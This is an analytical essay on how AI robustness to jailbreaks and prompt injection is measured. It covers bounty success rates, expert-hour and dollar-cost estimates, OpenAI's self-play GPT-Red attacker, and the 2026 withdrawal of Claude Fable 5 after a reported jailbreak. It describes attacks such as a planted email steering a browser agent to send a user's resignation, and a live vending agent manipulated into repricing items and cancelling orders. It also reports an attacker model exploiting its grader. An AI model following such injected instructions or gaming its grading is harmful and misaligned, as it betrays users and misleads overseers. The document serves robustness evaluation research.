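### Prize rules and denominators

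Before releasing Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, Anthropic worked with Gray Swan on a one-week bounty that used 11 new scenarios. Expert red-teamers attacked several companies' models without knowing which was which. Each person could submit at most one successful attack per scenario and model. The last column below converts each ASR into the average number of attempts per success.

| Model | ASR per attempt | Attempts per success |
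|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.19% | 526 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.19% | 526 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% | 71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.08% | 32 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.66% | 15 |

The highest rate for any model was 14.29%, or one success in seven attempts.

The limit of one success strongly affects these numbers. Suppose two people attack the same model in the same scenario, and one succeeds on half of all attempts and the other on one in a hundred. Under the limit, the better attacker stops after about two attempts and the other after about a hundred, so the ASR is about 2%. If both made 100 attempts with no limit, it would be about 26%. The limit lowers the ASR here because it gives the weaker attacker far more weight. It also encourages work on hard targets, since a red-teamer who has already broken the easy ones can earn more only by working on the hard ones.

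The bounty's success rate was calculated over every valid attempt, including the experiments people made before they found something that worked. This is reasonable for measuring effort but misleading as an estimate of how often a finished attack works, because an attacker can practise first and use only the version that succeeded. In the late-2025 contest, participants could look at the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of the attempts but 12.8% of the submissions.

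Anthropic also describes the 0.19% as the share of "unique attacks" that succeeded, which would be a different quantity if people often repeated attacks. A clearer figure for a bounty with this rule would be the share of red-teamers who broke each scenario and how many attempts they needed. That would treat each person's search as one trial, as Kaur recommends for adaptive testing.

Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 tied, but they had different weaknesses. In tool use, attacks succeeded 0.35% of the time against Sonnet 5 and never against Opus 4.8. In coding, they succeeded 0.1% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 0.41% against Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had also been more robust in coding against Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, but by a factor of more than 20 instead of about four. Rates this low can depend on a handful of successes. At 0.07%, the rate for both models in computer use, 3,000 attempts would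 produce about two.

The improvement from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 is easier to interpret than Claude's lead over other companies' models, because the same people attacked both Claude models in the same scenarios and week. The Claude models ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's products, while the other companies' models ran in their production configurations, which may have included safeguards. If those safeguards helped, the bounty understated Claude's lead. Anthropic calls the Claude results a lower bound on the robustness of its deployed systems. That is true only if nothing in the product makes the model less robust, and Anthropic later found in browser tests that passing some requests to an older model reduced robustness.

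The size of the prizes also matters. The late-2025 contest's $40,000 in prize money works out to less than $5 for each of the 8,648 successes. Many participants also compete for fun or reputation, but an attacker who expects to steal thousands of dollars has a reason to keep trying long after a contestant would have stopped.

### Hours of expert work

An expert team can work on one system for longer than most contestants would. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has done this with the leading AI companies, looking for universal jailbreaks in their systems. By late 2025 it had found one in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Because the team has broken every system it tested, it compares them by how long each took to break.

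An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one system, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, in another released six months later. UK AISI attributes the increase to extra layers of safeguards and faster fixes for the jailbreaks that testers find. It found little relation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack.

The two times measure different kinds of work. In the first test, the expert found and applied an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time its inventor spent on it. In the second, the expert had to develop a new one. The comparison still fairly describes how much work an expert needed to do to break each system at the time, but it would no longer hold if somebody published the second jailbreak.

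Xander Davies, who works on these tests at the institute, calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric". Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. This 30-fold difference is almost as large as the one between the two systems, so an expert-hours figure means little unless the tester names the type of request. Times also varied between models from different companies, from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

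A single search is also a very small sample. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of work, one success after seven hours is compatible, at the 95% level, with an average time to success of anywhere from about two hours to more than 270. The assumption is crude, since experts learn as they go, but the calculation shows roughly how little one search can establish. Several experts working separately would narrow the range.

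Attackers also change over time. Davies says that whenever defenders made progress, the institute's team developed more sophisticated attacks. If the team became more skilled in the six months between the two tests, the 40-fold difference understates how much the defences improved. A later team might also break the second system in less than seven hours, even if nobody had changed it.

### Dollars per jailbreak

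The research nonprofit FAR.AI tried to make effort easier to compare by automating the search for jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks down into 67 components. They assembled 1,000 attacks from these at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They tested all 1,500 attacks on requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

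Testing every attack on every request would have cost too much, so each attack first had to work on at least half of a sample of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24. Attacks that passed both stages were tested on all 72 requests in the domain and counted as universal if they worked on at least 75% of them. The table shows the July 2026 results for four models, with the estimated average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search.

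| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The first two costs are strong evidence of weakness, because the researchers found the jailbreaks and can show them to the developers. The amounts depend on who is searching. They are calculated for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and searches at random. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones, so an expert with the same tools would need one or two tries where random search needs about 16. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, therefore calls the figures optimistic and warns that they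 aren't market prices.

### Searches that find nothing

The costs for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are only lower bounds, because the search ended before it found anything. Statisticians call these censored observations, meaning that the true value lies beyond a limit by an unknown amount. Similarly, when a five-year medical study ends with some patients still alive, researchers know only that those patients survived for at least five years.

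If a team spends a budget B and finds no jailbreak, it has learned that its own search would have cost more than B. Another attacker could still succeed for less, through luck or a better method. If every dollar has the same small chance of buying a success, the rule of three puts the 95% lower limit on the average cost at only about a third of B. If no jailbreak of the kind the team was looking for exists, no budget would be large enough to find one.

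Timm and colleagues partly account for this by presenting their figure as a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a jailbreak, if one exists, and saying that the true cost may be unbounded. But even an average cost of $14,000 wouldn't stop every attacker with less money. If every dollar had the same chance of success, an attacker with $300 would have about a 2% chance of finding a jailbreak. If 100 such attackers searched independently, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one succeeded, and that person could share the jailbreak with the others.

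The announcement also states that every frontier model has a price to break. FAR.AI didn't break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so its results for them can't establish this. UK AISI's record of breaking every system it had tested is better evidence, but that record ends before these two models existed. We also can't rank the two models from FAR.AI's searches, because both found nothing.

Timm and colleagues also excluded methods that revise an attack in response to the target's replies, because running them at this scale would have been too expensive. They note that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. The $14,000 is therefore a bound on the cost of one kind of static search, and an adaptive attacker might pay less.

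Mistakes by the automated judge may also have hidden some jailbreaks. When people checked 600 responses, the judge had missed 23.6% of the real successes. If it missed that share for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would have scored about 73%, just short of the 75% threshold. Timm and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted, but they found similar error rates across models and think the comparison holds. The contrast between hundreds of jailbreaks and none is too large for the judge's errors to explain. The exact zeros are less certain, because the human check included few real successes against Claude or GPT models.

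### Comparing one round with the next

Contests can keep up with new products better than a fixed evaluation set can. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. A larger bounty followed in the autumn, offering $300,000 in prizes and adding new scenarios every week. It tested agents in the software that companies deploy, so its results can support claims about products, unlike those of the late-2025 contest.

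But new scenarios, models and rules make it hard to tell whether anything has improved. In an earlier Arena challenge, in spring 2025, people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times (Gray Swan, 2025). That success rate of 3.4% is nearly the same as the 3.2% in the contest later that year, but models may still have improved in between, because the later contest used different scenarios and usually required the attack to stay hidden. The latest challenge in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from November 2026, had success rates from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models. That range is also close to the one from a year earlier, and for the same reasons it can't establish a trend. Organisers could make rounds easier to compare by including the same older model and a few of the same scenarios each time.

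The participants change too, and their skill varies widely. One set of figures in the Gray Swan tracker covers 4,508 red-teamers, of whom 1,179 had broken anything. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Attacking an agent now usually takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. The company has added training and beginners' challenges to attract more participants. If the next contest produces fewer successful attacks, the models may have become more robust, or the people who could have broken them may not have entered.

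## Automated attackers trained alongside the model

A developer can train a model to attack the target instead of depending on whoever enters a contest. The automated attacker can start again whenever the target changes, so red-teaming can continue for as long as the developer pays for the computing.

### The loop for ChatGPT Atlas

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. Its agent mode lets a model read pages, click and type in the user's browser, often on sites where the user is logged in. In December 2025, OpenAI updated the agent because the company's automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injection. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the process behind the update.

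The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to hijack the browser agent. Before committing to an attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can then revise and retest the draft several times. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker has information that a criminal lacks.

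In the example OpenAI published, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI reports that the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that had not come up in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

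After a discovery like this, OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against the attacker, prioritizing the attacks that currently work. It had already released one such version to all Atlas users. Staff also study the successful attacks for weaknesses outside the model, such as in monitoring or the safety instructions the agent receives. The attacker then resumes its search against the updated system. OpenAI can also add new techniques to the search when it sees real attackers using them.

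OpenAI gave no success rates from before and after the update, so the Atlas case is evidence that the loop can find and fix an attack but doesn't measure how robust the browser became. The company compares prompt injection to online scams and says the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Its stated aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive.

OpenAI runs a similar programme for jailbreaks. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before releasing the model, and planned to continue automated red-teaming during deployment. When somebody reports a jailbreak, staff reproduce it, mitigate it and test again.

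### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general attacker that OpenAI built over the following months. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks train against each other.

A typical round starts with an ordinary task, such as answering a question by searching the web. The software pauses the defending model at a search result and gives GPT-Red a harmful goal, such as making the defender post a secret key to an outside address. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the response and revises. Once GPT-Red submits a final version, the software discards the practice runs, inserts the attack into the search result and resumes the defender.

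GPT-Red receives a reward if the final attack achieves its goal within the rules. The defender receives one if it resists the attack and also completes the user's task; otherwise it could get a perfect score by ignoring everything it reads. Jailbreaks need a different reward, because the user is the attacker and there may be no legitimate task to complete. A grader scores how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible, and GPT-Red is trained to raise this score while the defender is trained to lower it.

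The rules keep the attacks realistic. GPT-Red may edit one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, because a real attacker might control a web page but not the search engine that returns it. It can't change the user's own instruction files. Some tasks also limit the length of the attack or require it to match the format of the surrounding data. Programs and language models check every attack, and invalid attacks earn no reward.

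Within those limits, GPT-Red has better access than most outsiders. It usually receives the user's latest message and the text it will replace. It can query the defender a limited number of times and often receives the probabilities the defender assigned to its words.

Attackers in training also learned to exploit the grading. In one task, the defender had instructions not to use emojis or other symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. OpenAI later improved the grading for its tests of GPT-5.6.

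Early experiments with a single defender often produced an attacker that repeated one narrow kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different strengths, so the attacker had to look for each one's particular weaknesses. In one run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them. Continuing to train the defenders also helped. Attackers trained against fixed defenders did well against those defenders but worse against new ones, and were more likely to get stuck on one strategy.

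The researchers also compared an attacker that could see the results of its earlier queries with one that made the same number of independent attempts. The first succeeded more often, and the difference grew with the number of queries. This result agrees with the smaller experiment in which Jain and colleagues hid the attacker's history.

Training GPT-Red took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model in the GPT-5 series. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent others from using it to attack systems, so outsiders can't check how effective its attacks are.

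### GPT-Red against people and live systems

Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios recreated from the late-2025 contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. GPT-Red had not trained on any of these scenarios. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

The 13% human figure for GPT-5.1 is probably the success rate of individual attacks. Wallace and colleagues describe the measure as an average ASR, and participants in the contest together broke 35% of the scenarios even on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model. The share of scenarios that at least one person broke on GPT-5.1 was therefore probably much higher than 13%. Wallace and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human figure with a single attack per scenario, written without access to the target.

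GPT-5.5 did much better once it could try its drafts on the target, so part of GPT-Red's lead over people may come from testing its drafts in the same way. But GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 even when both made the same number of queries, which is better evidence that GPT-Red's training helped.

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against an AI agent from Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised in a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Attacks developed in a simulation can evidently work on a live system, though this simulation closely matched the real machine, and an outsider would have had to build their own.

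In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each had three runs to try to steal data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then got no further while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

### Old and new attacks in the same scenarios

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which comes in three versions: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Wallace and colleagues then used the contest's scenarios to test GPT-5.6 in two ways.

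GPT-5.6 resisted all the replayed attacks that people had written. The grader recorded one success, but a person checked it and found a grading error. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario, some succeeded, with an attack success rate below 4%.

A developer who ran only the replay would have reported complete resistance. The tests differed mainly in that people had written the old attacks against earlier models, while GPT-Red could try its drafts on GPT-5.6.

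OpenAI calculated the ASR of below 4% by dividing the number of successful attacks by the total number of queries to the defender. For Sol the result was 3.77%. If every query independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 18 queries. The 84% for GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios, so the two figures aren't comparable. Wallace and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because they used the same method on each model from GPT-5.3 onwards, and they found that the ASR fell with every release.

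These tests left out the safeguards in OpenAI's products, so Wallace and colleagues think the attack success rate overstates what real attackers would achieve. That is reasonable for an attacker no better than GPT-Red, but the rate may not overstate the success of one who uses methods GPT-Red never tries.

### Shared blind spots

GPT-Red supplied attacks for training GPT-5.6 and then helped measure its robustness. If GPT-Red never produces a certain kind of attack, GPT-5.6 isn't trained to resist it and the test doesn't include it. The measured attack success rate can then fall to almost zero while GPT-5.6 remains vulnerable to that kind of attack.

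GPT-Red's success against GPT-5.1 serves as a positive control, but a limited one. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 specifically to resist the attacks that GPT-Red finds, so the success rate on the older model is a poor guide to how likely GPT-Red is to find GPT-5.6's remaining weaknesses.

Wallace and colleagues tried to limit the problem by keeping some material out of GPT-5.6's training. They sorted one set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also held back all agentic coding data and one dataset from each broad type of task, such as web search. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. Some of the apparent failures may come from errors in labelling or grading.

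These results are good evidence that GPT-5.6 learned something more general than the attacks it trained on. They also show that it was much weaker against selected strong attacks than its ASR below 4% might suggest. But GPT-Red also wrote the attacks for the held-out tasks, so a test on unfamiliar coding tasks can still miss a weakness that GPT-Red fails to find elsewhere.

Human attacks are a better check on that gap. Besides the contest set, Wallace and colleagues used Tensor Trust, a collection from an online game in which players try to get past a model guarding a password. But both sets are fixed, and people wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed. Wallace and colleagues warn that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red has missed. OpenAI says it will continue to use human and third-party red-teaming alongside GPT-Red.

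GPT-Red can find new kinds of attack. An early version found that injected text could imitate the defender's reasoning, so that the defender treated the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. Attacks of this class succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against Sol. Outside researchers independently found the same class at around the same time. That is encouraging, but one shared discovery isn't enough to estimate how many classes outsiders would find that GPT-Red would miss.

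Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, jailbreaks, and attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. In OpenAI's test of multi-turn jailbreaks, Sol did only about as well as GPT-5.5, although it had made large gains against prompt injection. OpenAI treats that test as provisional, and the lack of improvement may have other causes, but it is what one would expect if the model improved mainly where its attacker had been trained most.

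### Tests by outsiders

Results from other attackers are the best available evidence on whether GPT-5.6 has weaknesses that GPT-Red underestimates. In July 2026 Anthropic published results for OpenAI's models on Gray Swan's IPI benchmark, whose attacks came from a later contest than the ones OpenAI had replayed. GPT-5.6 had hardly improved on its predecessor against these attacks, as the chance of a success within 15 attempts was 20.0% for Sol and 20.8% for GPT-5.5.

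Anthropic is a competitor, but OpenAI itself later reported an even higher rate for Sol on a larger version of the benchmark. Part of the explanation may be that the benchmark includes coding, which OpenAI had held out of GPT-5.6's training against GPT-Red, and on-screen computer use, where GPT-Red had less practice. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had also helped train GPT-5.5, which would make a further gain harder to see. But attackers can also target areas where the model hasn't trained.

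In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 with their own attacker, based on an open model with only 4 billion parameters. Two existing methods of training attackers by reinforcement learning produced no successful attacks on Terra or Luna across AgentDyn's 560 test cases, even with ten attempts per case. As in the *RAISED* tests, the attacker had no successes to learn from.

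Yin and colleagues solved this problem by training the attacker on increasingly hard targets, first GPT-5-nano, then Luna and finally Terra. The attacker broke Luna in 93.8% of cases within ten attempts and Terra in 45.0%. When the researchers left out the Luna stage, it broke Terra in only 1.6% of cases. A tester who stopped there could easily have concluded that Terra was highly robust.

The attacker had trained only on AgentDyn's GitHub tasks, but it also worked on shopping and everyday tasks. On AgentDojo, it succeeded against Terra in 29.9% of cases. A version that had trained only as far as Luna succeeded against Luna in 72.5%.

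The table compares these results with OpenAI's. The GPT-Red figures for the three versions come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

| Model | GPT-Red, per query | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Yin and colleagues, within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% | 7.3% (no training against Sol) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% | 45.0% |
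| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% | 93.8% |

The columns measure different things, so the numbers can be compared down a column but not across a row. The three models are about equally robust against GPT-Red, with Luna slightly ahead, but Luna was the weakest by a wide margin in both outside tests. Someone who chose Luna, the cheapest model, based on OpenAI's test would have seen no sign of this weakness.

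This is strong evidence that the GPT-Red test missed something important about Luna, but it doesn't prove that GPT-Red can't find the attacks that worked. The outside tests used different tasks, and Yin and colleagues ran the models with medium reasoning effort, while OpenAI used roughly the equivalent of high. Running GPT-Red on AgentDyn would help settle the question, but only OpenAI can do that.

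The 7.3% for Sol is also weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker had trained against Terra and never against Sol. When Yin and colleagues trained their attacker against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, its success rate rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. The retrained attacker then succeeded in 73.9% of cases against Muse Spark 1.3 without further training, although Meta had reported that the newer version was more resistant to injections.

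### A second attacker for the next model

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it checked that old jailbreaks no longer worked and ran new rounds of attacks with its latest attackers, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It also separated training from testing more clearly. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. The attackers in the multi-turn test were also new to the model and quite different from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models on both kinds of test.

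Testing the model against a second attacker is a direct remedy for shared blind spots, and a better one than holding back tasks, but it works only to the extent that the two attackers differ. Attackers from the same company may start from similar models and learn from similar examples, so an outside attacker is a stronger check.

OpenAI continued to use GPT-Red to measure progress on indirect prompt injection. Astra resisted 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23%, so the ASR fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On the larger version of Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance of a success within 15 attempts fell about threefold, from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the units differ and OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on for Gray Swan's benchmark. Still, Astra improved substantially on attacks written by people, which GPT-5.6 had not done on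 the benchmark's earlier version. GPT-Red's figures alone would have suggested a much larger gain.

At 0.21%, GPT-Red has little room to measure further progress on indirect injections. For direct injections, where the user tries to override the developer's instructions, OpenAI already considers its test saturated, with Astra resisting 99.99% of them. An attacker that almost never succeeds also has little to learn from, which is what stopped the older attackers on GPT-5.6. OpenAI will need stronger or different attackers to keep its loop useful.

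Outside attackers can still often break some of the newer models. Yin and colleagues trained an attacker against GPT-5.6 Terra. It also broke GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same generation as Astra, in 47.3% of AgentDyn cases within ten attempts, even though it had never practiced on Luna.

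## A deployment case, Claude Fable 5 in 2026

When OpenAI tests a model with GPT-Red, it controls the attacker and decides what counts as a success, but a developer can do neither once a model is on sale. Claude Fable 5 is a well-documented example. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, with detailed claims about its robustness, and withdrew it three days later because of a US government order that followed a reported jailbreak.

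Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners for defensive security work. Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so the case for selling Fable 5 to the public depended on its safeguards. A probe of the model's internal activity flags suspicious exchanges, and a classifier then determines which ones to block.

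### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Anthropic announced that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. It also disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. The table summarises the main outside tests of the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic described in the system card.

| Tester | Safeguards attacked | Effort | Result |
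|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Similar ones, on Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5's | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single questions, partial success on longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Similar ones, on Opus 4.8 | About five days on each of two methods | An exploit for the Firefox browser and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
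| ALICE | Similar ones, on Opus 4.8 | Not stated | No task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful request answered |

The 1,000 hours come from the public bounty, where participants attacked Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. The figure is Anthropic's estimate for about 100,000 attempts, an average of 36 seconds each, so many must have been brief. Participants in both bounties also couldn't automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker may be able to do.

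Two testers tried to get past the same safeguards with single questions about cyberattacks, and only one succeeded. The unnamed partner used jailbreaks that were already public, and none worked. UK AISI's red-teamers developed their own and had one working within a few hours. They then spent about two more days extending it to tasks in which the model acts over many steps. The model sometimes carried out several harmful steps, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task. UK AISI called these results interim, warned against comparing the times with those for other models, and was still testing when Anthropic released Fable 5.

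At launch, Anthropic said that outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak on long tasks of this kind. Three days later, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that no tester had found one, without limiting the claim to such tasks. UK AISI's method already drew answers to single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Whether the broader claim was true therefore depends on whether a method has to work on long tasks to count as universal.

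A test with Anthropic's own automated attacker gave better evidence that the safeguards made a difference. The attacker had up to 400 turns for each of a set of short hacking tasks and could start again after being blocked. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. The two older models serve as positive controls, since the attacker usually succeeded against them.

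Anthropic expected the safeguards to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts, but it didn't specify what kind of jailbreak would count as a failure. UK AISI had already disproved the prediction within hours if any jailbreak counts, but the events of June didn't disprove it if only a universal one does.

### From launch to withdrawal

Shortly after the release, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers on topics including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that getting past the model's own refusals doesn't disable the separate classifiers.

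Pliny and Anthropic defined "jailbreak" differently. If Fable 5 gave answers that its rules forbid, it was jailbroken in the ordinary sense. Anthropic counted only cases in which someone gets past the core safeguards and obtains meaningful help with something very dangerous. Its definition is closer to what the public has reason to fear, but the company also judged whether the screenshots met it.

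A second finding had far greater consequences. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Cai and Haslett (2026) reported for Politico in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House on June 11. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the administration had asked for feedback. Senior officials then spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

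At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the directive as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

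The administration and Anthropic described the finding differently. The administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a jailbreak. CNAS writes that officials had heard of successes by researchers at several companies besides Amazon, though Anthropic mentions only Amazon's in its later account. Anthropic said that the directive gave no details of the security concern, and that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

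The government's complaint was also about Anthropic's conduct. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Even perfect pre-launch evidence about the safeguards wouldn't have addressed that part of the complaint, which concerned how the company reacted after launch.

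### Which claims the finding refuted

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) says that Fable 5's guardrails were meant to stop anyone from using the model to create cyberattacks, and that somebody bypassed this restriction within days. Anthropic maintained that its claims still held, and both positions are defensible because they concern different claims.

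Amazon's finding shows that Fable 5 can be jailbroken. Anthropic had never claimed otherwise, and it had already reported UK AISI's jailbreak in its system card.

The claim that no tester has found a universal jailbreak is about the results of a search, and a technique that works on a narrow range of requests doesn't refute it. Anthropic repeated the claim on June 30, and FAR.AI's search in July found no universal jailbreak either.

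The number of jailbreaks alone cannot settle whether Fable 5 was safe to release. That also depends on how much an attacker would gain, whether the developer would notice the misuse, and how quickly it could respond. Anthropic justified the release by arguing that jailbreaks would be either narrow or very expensive to produce, and that monitoring would catch successful attacks. To support the monitoring, it required 30-day retention of customer data. A single narrow jailbreak could defeat this argument if it gave access to something dangerous enough, even if nobody found a universal one.

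Anthropic therefore tried to show that Amazon's technique had not given access to anything dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could also find the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

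This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the vulnerabilities were easy and don't show how much a jailbroken Fable 5 would help with hard ones. Anthropic's robustness tests have the same limitation, because the company chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill. Someone with a universal jailbreak could have completed all of those tasks and still done little beyond what a weaker model could do.

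To measure the danger, testers would have to try the technique on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to such models, but its published account doesn't describe such a test.

The White House seems to have applied a much stricter standard. *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* (Park, 2026) relays a WIRED report that officials made release conditional on blocking every jailbreak, which security experts consider impossible. Anthropic had objected on June 12 that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. A government can reasonably hold a model with these abilities to a higher standard than others, but if no developer can prevent every jailbreak, it has to specify which ones are unacceptable.

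### The return and the fix

On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. After a review, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 came back on July 1, after 19 days.

Claude Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too sparse to help an attacker. That figure covers one known technique, which the classifier was built to stop. Anthropic didn't publish the number of cases or say whether anyone had revised the technique to get past the classifier. If the miss rate were exactly 1% and attempts were independent, an attacker would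 have an even chance of getting through at least once in 69 tries.

The fix also made the product less useful. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards used before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive, so this is a significant endorsement if Anthropic reported it accurately. It also means that government testers thought highly of the old safeguards even though Amazon's researchers had bypassed them.

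The episode gives a rough idea of how quickly a developer can produce a fix. Jassy contacted the White House on June 11, and Anthropic announced the new classifier 19 days later. The technical work may have taken much less time, since the company was also negotiating with the government. But the model was offline and Anthropic was under intense pressure, so the next fix might take longer.

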